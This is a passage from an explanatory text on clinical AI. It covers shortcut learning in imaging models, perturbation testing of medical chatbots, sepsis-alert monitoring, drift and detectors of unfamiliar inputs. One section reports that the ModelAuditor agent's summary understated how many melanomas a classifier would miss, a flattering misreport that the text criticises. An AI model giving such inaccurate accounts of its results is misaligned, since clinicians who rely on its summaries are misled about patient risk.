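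Winkler and colleagues suspect that many melanomas in the training photographs had ink beside them, and advise clinics to keep ink out of any image that such a network will assess.

### Cues that reveal the hospital

Ink is easy to add or leave out, but X-rays from different hospitals differ in so many small ways that nobody can change only the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) changed the training data instead in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

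The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from a health network in Indiana. The gap between Mount Sinai and the NIH was so large that ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on images from both places had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone.

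The effect on false alarms was larger. For each test set, the team picked the threshold that caught 95% of the pneumonia cases. Specificity was 70.6% on the pooled images but 23.0% in Indiana, which had supplied no training images. A hospital in Indiana that relied on the pooled result would expect the system to flag about three in ten patients without pneumonia, but it would flag nearly eight in ten.

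To test whether the network was using the difference between hospitals, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise at the training hospitals is clear, but the Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 pneumonia cases.

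Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many developers created the most extreme form of this problem by taking all their Covid X-rays from one source and all their other X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The models' AUC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources, but 0.70 to 0.76 on images from new hospitals.

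They then changed single features. X-rays usually carry a small letter or metal token that shows which side is left or right, and its style differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these side markers between one Covid image and one image without Covid. The model reports log odds, which convert to probabilities as follows:

| Image | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
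|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| No Covid | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | 49.8% |

Neither decision flips at a threshold of 50%, but at 10% the patient without Covid becomes a false alarm. The same change can pass the test at one threshold and fail it at another, so a hospital has to run the test at the threshold it will use and repeat it whenever it adjusts that threshold.

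Any edit to an image may change the score slightly, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the score of the Covid image as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the other image's score as much.

Testing at a new hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and the networks had an AUC of at least 0.94 even on images from new hospitals. If Covid were more common in men at both the old and new hospitals, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

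### Editing one disease into an X-ray

Newer chest X-ray models still respond to the wrong features. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease to X-rays with no abnormal findings, then checked whether the scores for other diseases changed. They tested four existing models, including two foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets for many uses.

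In all four models, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. Ark+, a foundation model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its other scores by 20 to 58 percentile points.

Some of those increases were probably correct, because the generator often added findings the researchers had not asked for. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images with added oedema, which makes medical sense, but also in 35% to 50% of the images with other added diseases. A patient's score can also rise 20 percentile points and remain below the threshold, so the study shows that the scores respond to unrelated disease but not how many false alarms would follow.

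Training a new model on both real and edited images removed most of the effect and raised the AUC for oedema on NIH images to 0.901, compared with 0.766 for a similar model trained only on real images. But each edited image had only one requested disease, and when one disease was present, the new model tended to score the others too low. This resembles the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues described, in which correcting overreaction causes underreaction.

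### Why removing one shortcut may leave others

A model's prediction from an X-ray can have little to do with medicine. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks did better than chance, even though knees don't contain this information in any medical sense. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an announcement from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, calls the accuracy surprising. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 paper on how doctors talk about AI, calls it moderate.

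This probably happened because the images came from several clinics, which differed in their equipment and their patients' diets. A network that can identify the clinic from an X-ray can predict the patient's diet slightly better than chance. Sex may also have contributed, since men and women drink different amounts of beer.

The researchers tried to remove such cues, with only marginal success. According to Hill, a network prevented from using one cue would learn another it had previously ignored. Removing one cue does little if several others also identify the clinic. Suppose five features of an image each point to the correct one of two clinics 80% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote of all five is right 94% of the time. If the developer removes one feature, the remaining four are still right 90% of the time, and even one feature alone is right 80% of the time.

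Real X-rays may contain far more than five irrelevant features. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the side marker would leave the hospital cues in the other regions.

Passing a test on one feature therefore rules out a problem with that feature only. A hospital can test for everything a scanner adds at once by imaging the same patients on two machines, as Winkler and colleagues did when they photographed the same moles twice. Extra X-rays expose patients to radiation, however, so they need a good reason. The problem can also spread between products. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 set of tools for finding shortcuts in a model's internal numbers, warns that a shortcut in a large pre-trained model can pass to many clinical systems built on it.

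### When the threshold is advice to stay at home

A language model that answers patients' messages may have no visible score, but its advice still divides patients into those who should seek care and those who can stay at home. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way a patient writes can change which group the model puts them in.

The researchers used 61 messages from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. They altered each message in nine ways, then asked four models for advice on each version three times. Another language model recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

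Language models can give different answers to the same message, so some answers would flip even if the message were unchanged. Suppose a model advises staying at home in 90% of its answers to a message. Two answers to that message will disagree 18% of the time. If writing the message in capitals lowers the share to 80%, an answer to the original and an answer to the capitalized version will disagree 26% of the time. The capitals account for the extra eight percentage points. Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted this background rate. The table gives some of their results for advice to manage at home, averaged over the models.

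| Change to the message | Extra flips (percentage points) | Extra cases wrongly told to manage at home (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital that tracked accuracy alone would have missed the increase in patients wrongly told to stay at home. Women received that wrong advice more often than men.

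The first two rows are the least convincing because a small language model rewrote those messages. A dramatic rewrite may make a symptom sound worse, which could justify different advice, though it would be odd for a worse-sounding symptom to lead to more advice to stay at home. A simple program changed the letter case and added the typing errors. Those edits don't change the medical facts, so the resulting flips in advice are harder to justify.

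In a separate test with 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exam questions, changes of this kind lowered diagnostic accuracy by about seven points. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points when the model questioned a simulated patient over several turns and by 7.5 when it read the whole case at once, so the figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' description of the problem as worse in conversation.

The flip rate can also miss an effect when a model's answers to the same message vary from run to run. If a model advises staying at home in half its answers to a message, two of those answers will disagree 50% of the time. If a typing error raises that share to 90%, an answer to the original message and an answer to the altered one will still disagree 50% of the time, so the flip rate shows no effect. A hospital can avoid this by running each version many times and comparing how often the model advises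 staying at home.

The four models (GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med) are old, and their error rates are a poor guide to current products. Later research has looked at other influences on a model's answer. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o became less accurate when the prompt stated an outside opinion assertively, and recommends hedged wording. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) examines how patients frame their questions, for example by presuming that the treatment works.

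*Same Facts, Different Updates*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, asked models to divide a medical resource between two people, then added one sentence about a contrasting patient. The models behaved differently depending on whether their first answer was still in view. A tester should therefore start a new conversation for each version of a message, unless the product itself keeps earlier answers in view.

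Clinicians might not pass this test themselves. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) includes responses to altered cases from both clinicians and language models, so a model can be compared with clinicians, which is fairer than requiring that its decisions never flip.

### Which features are irrelevant

All these tests assume that somebody knows which features should not matter. For ink and capital letters that is easy. Age, sex, the ordering department and the scanner are harder, because each may carry real information about risk. Formally, a feature F is irrelevant if it adds nothing to the rest of the evidence x:

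P(disease | x, F) = P(disease | x)

By this definition, the department was relevant at Mount Sinai. Among patients whose X-rays came from portable machines, 41.1% of those on the wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. If an X-ray indicates a 40% risk for an emergency patient, it indicates about 49% for a ward patient, assuming the image is equally informative in both places. With a threshold of 45%, the two patients should get different decisions. A model that didn't use the department would give both patients the same decision and, on average, do more harm than one that used it.

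There are also good reasons to keep a patient's location out of the score. The doctor who reads the score already knows where the patient is. If the score includes the extra risk from the ward and the doctor adds it again, the 49% becomes 58%. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department also used machines from different manufacturers, and Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell the two apart in every test image. If the hospital swapped the machines, a model that had learned this cue would raise the scores of the wrong patients. And a model that links illness to certain places does worst for patients whose illness nobody expects, such as those with the unexpected collapsed lungs described earlier.

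Age and sex are harder to test because they may also have biased the recorded diagnoses. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, gives the example of doctors underdiagnosing heart failure in women. A model trained on their records may underestimate women's risk. Comparing its predictions with the recorded diagnoses for each sex would not reveal the error, because the records also understate how many women have heart failure.

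Even a careful study can misjudge which features are irrelevant. Gourabathina and colleagues print a Reddit message from a 55-year-old woman asking when heart flutters call for medicine to prevent a stroke. For one such heart rhythm disorder, doctors long used a stroke-risk score that added a point for being female, so a change in advice after swapping her gender isn't clearly an error.

A hospital can handle most of this by deciding, before the test, what each feature is allowed to do:

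| Feature | Legitimate influence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ink, side markers, typing errors, letter case | None | Flips should be no more common than after a random edit or a repeat run |
| Scanner and image processing | None, once the model has the relevant facts about the patient | Same patients on both machines, or closely matched groups |
| Ordering department | Real differences in risk, if the reader doesn't also add them | Predicted against observed risk in each department |
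| Age and sex | Real differences in the disease | Predicted against observed risk in each group, using diagnoses that don't depend on who doctors chose to test |

If the hospital wants age or department to count, the safest way is to enter it as a recorded input. Staff can then see how much it moves the score and remove it if circumstances change. A network can also infer age from the image, so the flip test is still necessary.

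### Whether clinicians notice

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested whether clinicians catch a model's bad reasons, and whether displaying those reasons helps. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time.

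A reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when it came with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the result. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Their heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but this did not help the clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

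The clinicians worked from written cases rather than with their own patients, and heatmaps are only one kind of explanation. Other explanations or special training might work better. But a hospital has no basis for relying on doctors with heatmaps to catch shortcuts, so it needs to find the shortcuts before the system goes into use.

Heatmaps are more useful to the people who do that testing. They drew attention to the ink in the melanoma study and the side markers in the Covid study, but in both cases the convincing evidence came from changing the feature and measuring the result.

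### Automated audits

Designing these tests takes time and skill, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, which uses a language model to audit medical image classifiers. After the user describes where the classifier will run, ModelAuditor chooses from 22 kinds of image change, such as dimmer light, blur and rotation. It applies the chosen changes to a sample of images, by default a tenth of the dataset, and writes a report with suggested repairs. An audit takes up to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about half a dollar.

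In one ModelAuditor audit, the user described a plan to run a melanoma classifier on smartphone photographs from rural clinics. When ModelAuditor changed the brightness of the images, the classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.59 to 0.47. ModelAuditor also found that the classifier did best when the mole was centred and slightly enlarged. The classifier's AUC later dropped by more than 15% on an outside collection of photographs with uneven lighting and untidy backgrounds. That fits the audit's findings, but these photographs differed from the training images in many ways, so we can't tell which differences caused the drop.

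Kuhn and Buettner retrained classifiers for tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images with the changes that ModelAuditor recommended, and report that this recovered 15% to 25% of the performance lost on new data. A standard set of image changes did less well and made the skin classifiers worse.

The written report on the melanoma classifier understated how many melanomas the classifier would miss. It warned that under typical clinic lighting the classifier "would miss every third melanoma", but a sensitivity of 0.47 means it would miss more than half. It was missing 41% even before the brightness changed. The error is serious because a busy clinician would probably read the sentence and skip the table.

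ModelAuditor also reports overall measures such as sensitivity and AUC, which can hide how many patients gained an alert and how many lost one. If sensitivity falls from 0.59 to 0.47, at least 12 in every 100 melanomas lost their alert, but more may have lost it while others gained one. Such figures are rough because the default sample is only a tenth of the dataset, which would contain about 20 melanomas if the full dataset had 200. The 22 changes are also general, so they would not include a particular surgeon's ink or one hospital's side markers unless somebody added them.

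At that price, the audit is cheap enough for a hospital to run first to see which general changes deserve attention. The hospital's own staff then need to add local features, count the flips at the intended threshold and check every number in the summary against the results.

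## Monitoring a threshold in use and finding the cause of a change

A hospital can run all these tests before a system goes live, but its patients, machines and records keep changing afterwards. Staff need to notice when a threshold stops working and find out why before choosing a permanent fix. Some warning signs appear within minutes, but firm evidence about missed patients can take years.

### Signals in the order they arrive

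| Signal | Rough delay | Underreaction it can reveal | Overreaction it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or missing inputs | Minutes to hours | Patients scored without the test that would have raised their score | Scores driven by default or impossible values |
| Distribution of scores | Days | A general fall in scores | A general rise, or a rise on one machine |
| Alert rate | Days to weeks | Only faults that remove many alerts | Faults that add many false alarms |
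| Agreement with clinicians | Days to weeks | Patients treated for the condition without an alert | Alerts that clinicians dismiss |
| Confirmed outcomes | Weeks to years | Sick patients among those not flagged | Well patients among those flagged |

Missing inputs can make a model's scores unreliable. Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, makes the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The second version is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that 10% to 30% of sepsis patients, depending on the health system, met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. No threshold could have caught them in time, because they had no reliable score. A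 hospital can track this gap daily by counting new patients without a blood count, long before anyone confirms who had sepsis.

Monitoring the distribution of scores also requires no diagnoses. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a scanner that adds 0.5 to every score would show up in the average of the first 100 patients, since chance alone rarely moves that average by more than 0.2. A new form of disease would not show up if, for example, 20 of 10,000 patients have it and each scores 2 points lower than patients with the old form, because the average would change by only 0.004.

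Monitoring the alert rate can fail in the same way. In that example, the new form removed only 14 alerts, so 14 extra false alarms from another cause would leave the rate unchanged even as the number of missed patients nearly doubled.

Clinicians usually form an opinion before the final diagnosis is available, so each week staff can review the patients clinicians treated for the condition without an alert and the alerts clinicians dismissed. The new form of disease would probably appear first among the patients treated without an alert. But clinicians who see the alerts may defer to them, and a model may agree with clinicians only because it has learned to follow their actions.

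Confirmed outcomes are the best evidence, but they take the longest to arrive. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also tracking a substitute outcome that is known sooner, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. If the AUC for the substitute drops, staff know to look closer, though they still don't know how many patients the system will miss.

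### The Epic sepsis model

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a check by Karandeep Singh and colleagues of the first version of the Epic model at the university's hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Sepsis was present in 12% of the flagged stays.

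Singh attributes the gap to the labels. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already recognised. At Michigan, the model flagged only 183 sepsis patients (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics. Agreement between its alerts and clinicians' orders is weak evidence that the model is useful, because the orders often came first.

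The Covid-19 pandemic then tested the alert rate as a warning sign. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at the same threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before the first Covid case in each health system, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert on an average day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did.

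Part of that rise came from a drop in the number of patients, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and healthier patients stayed away. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a rate of 14%. The drop in patients doesn't explain the other 410 alerts a day. Some of these may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so the alert rate shows that something had changed but not whether the threshold was wrong.

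It could have shown this early. Up to the week of the first case, the weekly rate averaged 9.1% and varied so little that a limit three standard deviations above the average would have been about 10.3%. The rate passed that limit the following week, at 10.6%, even though the number of alerts had fallen slightly, from 921 a day to 911. Michigan paused its alerts at least a week later, after nurses complained. (A single hospital's rate fluctuates more than the combined rate of 24, so its limit would have to be wider.)

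The second version performed better than the first in the 2026 study of 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The second version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues used only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, so its performance does not depend entirely on what clinicians already suspected.

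However, the model's thresholds don't transfer between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis patients, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 37 at Emory in Atlanta and 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Every site had already tuned the model to its own past patients, but this evidently did not put the scores on a common scale. At these thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

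Measured performance also depends on whether a hospital evaluates each patient once or every prediction separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied a version of the system without local tuning at three Boston-area hospitals. It ran silently, scoring live patients without showing the scores to those treating them. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, and 14.5% of patients flagged at a threshold of 25 had sepsis. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as some hospitals do to spare staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53.

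When they judged single scores over 12 hours, Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85, perhaps because their sites had tuned the model. A hospital that changes its counting rule or its muting policy will record a change in performance even if the model stays the same. It should settle on its counting rule before monitoring starts.

### A slow rise with a stable AUC

The pandemic caused an abrupt change, but a threshold's performance can also decline slowly. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), researchers from the software company Dedalus HealthCare and elsewhere built models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury for two German hospitals. They trained each model on data from earlier years, fixed its threshold and applied both to data from later years.

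The AUCs showed no significant change at either hospital. At the community hospital, though, the alert rate rose for all three conditions:

| Condition | Alert rate, 2018 | Alert rate, 2021 | Patients with the condition, 2018 | Patients with the condition, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 11.9% | 17.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Delirium | 10.8% | 15.4% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Acute kidney injury | 22.4% | 26.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

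Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, so almost all the extra sepsis alerts must have been false. The increase started before the pandemic, and the researchers suspect that it came from longer patient records, which gave the models more observations that could trigger an alert. At the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, records also grew longer but alert rates stayed about the same. A rule for acceptable drift that works at one hospital may therefore be wrong for another.

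The study found no significant loss of net benefit and concluded that the models were as useful as before. But net benefit gives false alarms very little weight at such low thresholds. At the community hospital's sepsis threshold of 2.67%, 36 false alarms count about as much as one missed case. Five more false alarms per 100 patients therefore lower net benefit as much as missing one or two more cases per 1,000 patients. A loss that small is hard to detect statistically, but nurses answering the alerts would notice the extra alarms much sooner.

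### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Software called an out-of-distribution detector tries to identify unusual patients when the system scores them, which none of these signals does. It compares each new image with the training images and gives a second score for how unfamiliar it looks, so staff can send the strangest cases to a person. This second score needs its own threshold, and one that passes 95% of ordinary images will still flag 500 of every 10,000 ordinary images.

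Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 detectors that work with an already trained model. They used 14 datasets in three groups, with increasingly unfamiliar images:

| Original task | Same task, changed images | Different content | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing cells on tissue slides | Another slide scanner | Other tumour types, some from dogs | Cervical cells |
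| Instruments in gallbladder surgery | Smoke in the picture | Other instruments and operations | Cataract surgery |
| Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI | Another MRI machine or setting | Strokes, tumours and CT scans | Hearts and abdomens |

Detectors that do best on everyday photographs often don't do best on medical images, so a hospital can't choose one by reputation. Gutbrod and colleagues also found gaps for certain kinds of change. A hospital should test a detector on the less obvious changes, because a new scanner or an unfamiliar tumour is far more likely than a heart scan sent to a dementia model by mistake. Roy and colleagues' detector for unseen skin conditions, described earlier, had trouble with these less obvious changes.

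Detectors can also miss things that are obvious to a person. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations on seven benchmarks. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

In one test, the researchers trained a network to classify skin lesions using photographs without ink or colour charts, then gave the detectors photographs that contained one or the other. They had sorted 11,355 images by the colour of the ink or chart. One common detector, the Mahalanobis score, had a 31.5% higher AUC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most of the detectors did significantly worse when the ink or chart differed in colour from the lesion. To check whether other differences between the photographs explained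 this, the researchers also recoloured the charts and changed nothing else in the images.

The likely explanation is that some detectors, including the Mahalanobis score, give less weight to features that already vary a lot among the training images. Colour seems to be one such feature, so even a striking colour barely raises the unfamiliarity score. Removing the colour-sensitive features reduced the problem for several detectors. Purple was also among the harder colours to detect, which matters because violet surgical ink caused the false melanoma alarms described earlier.

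A model can classify an unfamiliar image correctly. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, Kutlu and Çolak (2026) found that one heart-murmur network did far better on the collection of recordings that lay further from its training data. They also compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, and the one that best identified doubtful cases among familiar recordings did not reliably give higher estimates for unfamiliar ones. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can help decide which cases a person should see first, but cases it doesn't flag still need the usual safeguards.

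### When an alert changes the outcome

Even confirmed outcomes can mislead once staff act on the alerts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless they are treated. The system flags 150 patients, including 80 of the 100, and prompt treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 80. The hospital's records then show 60 deteriorations, 40 among flagged patients and 20 among the others.

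| Measure | True value | Value from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Specificity | 830 of 900 (92%) | 830 of 940 (88%) |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 150 (53%) | 40 of 150 (27%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 830 of 850 (98%) | 830 of 850 (98%) |

The system appears to perform worse as treatment becomes more effective. If treatment saved all 80 patients, the recorded sensitivity would be zero. A hospital that relied on these figures without accounting for treatment might retrain or switch off a system that was saving lives.

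Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) compare several remedies in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. A hospital can hide the output for a random sample of patients and measure the model's performance on them. This is a fair test, but it becomes hard to justify once the alert is part of normal care. The hospital can also track whether patients do better overall, but their outcomes also depend on the treatment and on whether staff trust the alert. Adding treatment as an input to the model can make the problem worse, because sicker patients get more treatment and the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger.

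Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and adding them back. If e is the share of all patients whom the alerts saved,

true sensitivity = 1 − (share of all patients who were unflagged and deteriorated) ÷ (recorded share who deteriorated + e)

In the example this is 1 − 0.02 ÷ (0.06 + 0.04), or 80%. To estimate e, the hospital multiplies the share of patients treated by the average benefit of treatment, before and after the system was introduced, and takes the difference. In simulations where treatment became 16 percentage points more common, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% and the recorded positive predictive value by about 65%, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

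The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's benefit, which can be wrong if treated and untreated patients differ in ways the records don't capture. It also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

The last row of the table needs no correction as long as the system affects care only through its alerts. Unflagged patients then get the same care as they would without the system, so deteriorations among them are real misses. These deteriorations are the most trustworthy outcome to monitor for underreaction, although their number also rises when the condition becomes more common. For overreaction, clinicians can review a sample of alerts and judge whether each patient needed attention, using only what staff knew at the time. As a longer-term solution, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic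 models* describes building models that predict what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment.

Alerts can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. In the 2026 Epic study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt both orders, which made it more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that sepsis rates stayed near their historical levels and that all four sites had already used alerts from the first version.

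A model does more harm when it wrongly predicts death for patients whom treatment could save. If doctors withhold treatment because of the prediction, the patients die and the model appears accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that such a model can keep a good AUC while it harms patients, and that a falling AUC can be a sign that a model is helping them.

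### Finding the cause

When a signal changes, staff should first find out when and where the change began. A jump that starts on the day of a software update, or on only one machine, suggests acquisition shift. Staff should then compare similar patients. In the Boston-area study, a threshold of 25 flagged about 1% of patients under 34 but about a third of those over 69, so a winter with more elderly patients would raise the alert rate even if nothing was wrong with the model.

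Arithmetic can often rule out prevalence shift. If sensitivity and specificity hold, then

change in alert rate = change in prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first Epic model at Michigan, the term in brackets was about 0.16. If sepsis had risen from 7% of hospital stays to 13%, the alert rate would have risen by only one percentage point. A much larger rise in the alert rate would need another explanation.

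A change in how cases are labelled can make a model suddenly seem better or worse. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three accepted definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The second Epic model was running silently, so its alerts could not have affected the outcomes, and its scores were identical in all three comparisons. With the definition used in training, 2.9% of visits had sepsis and the model's AUC was 0.89. The figures were 1.2% and 0.94 with the definition behind federal quality reports, and 2.0% and 0.85 with the one for public health surveillance. To detect this problem, staff can have the same reviewers label a mixed sample of old and new cases by one definition, without telling them which are which.

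The remaining question is whether the model still ranks patients well. Kutlu and Çolak's murmur study shows how to tell a misplaced threshold from poor ranking. They trained nine neural networks and two simpler models on heart recordings from 753 children. They tested the networks on a mixed collection, mostly from adults and made with various devices, and on 1,000 clean recordings, 800 of them from people with valve disease. For each network they compared the default threshold of 0.5, a threshold chosen on the children's recordings, and the best possible threshold, chosen using the test labels. The table shows balanced accuracy for four results.

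| Network | Test recordings | Default threshold | Best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-MLP | Clean | 0.502 | 0.902 |
| PCG-MambaConformer | Clean | 0.856 | 0.967 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Mixed | 0.662 | 0.679 |
| MaxViT | Mixed | 0.620 | 0.682 |

Hybrid-MLP caught only 0.4% of the abnormal recordings in the clean set, so it looked useless. With the best threshold it caught 82%, at a specificity of 98.5%, so only the threshold had been wrong. On the mixed recordings, even the best threshold raised balanced accuracy by just 0.022 on average across the nine networks. No real user could do better than that, so moving the threshold could not have helped much.

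Hybrid-MLP scored 0.502 with the threshold chosen on the children's recordings. That threshold gave good sensitivity and specificity on the clean recordings for only one network, PCG-MambaConformer. A hospital therefore needs enough local cases with confirmed diagnoses to make the comparison reliable before it can tell which problem it has.

The same test is useful for individual diseases. One of the other networks caught 17% of the recordings with mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) and 5.5% of those with mitral valve prolapse (a valve that bulges backwards). Its AUC for distinguishing recordings with the disease from normal ones was 0.780 for stenosis and 0.518 for prolapse. Lowering the threshold should catch many more cases of stenosis, but for prolapse it would do little better than selecting recordings at random.

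Poor ranking can have more than one cause. In the mixed collection, "abnormal" included coronary artery disease, which often produces no murmur, so part of the failure came from testing murmur detectors on cases without murmurs. The networks also still contained some useful information. PCG-MambaConformer's AUC on the mixed recordings was 0.601, but a simple classifier trained on its internal values and the collection's own labels reached 0.925. The collection doesn't identify patients, so recordings from one person may have been in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the 0.925. Still, refitting the last stage of a model on local cases may be worth trying before building a new one.

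These comparisons lead to different remedies:

| Cause | Scores of confirmed sick and well patients | AUC | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition shift | Both groups move, on one machine or from one date | Often steady within each machine | Correct the machine or its settings, or set a threshold for it |
| Prevalence shift | Neither group moves, but their proportions change | Steady | Correct the probabilities and keep a threshold based on harms |
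| Changed labels | Patients switch groups, but their scores stay the same | Changes until one definition covers all cases | Relabel the cases and leave the threshold alone |
| Changed practice | Scores move where testing, recording or treatment changed | May hold or fall | Restore the old meaning of the input, or retrain |
| Lost ranking | The two groups overlap more | Falls, even with checked labels | Refit or retrain the model, or withdraw it |

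A change can have several causes at once, such as a new scanner arriving in the same month as a new referral policy. Staff should then correct the cause they are surest of and repeat the comparisons, because the remaining change may look different.

### Acting before the cause is known

This work takes time, and statisticians disagree about what to do in the meantime. Many researchers advise recalibrating a model as soon as its probabilities stop matching outcomes. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object that this can hide the real problem.

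They imagine a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital A built the model, and its probabilities are wrong at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If Hospital B is unusual, a version recalibrated there will do worse than the original at most other hospitals. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's methods, the recalibrated version will soon be wrong even at Hospital B.

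Their real examples show that the cause of a change may also call for a different repair. Research studies of prostate cancer record every relative with the disease, but ordinary clinics tend to note only striking cases, so a recorded family history indicates a higher risk in a clinic than in a study. Adjusting every patient's probability by the same amount would not fix this, because the meaning of only one input has changed. Once researchers understand the difference, they can allow for it at other clinics without a new study at each one. This matters for small hospitals because many American intensive care units have fewer than five beds and could never collect enough cases alone.

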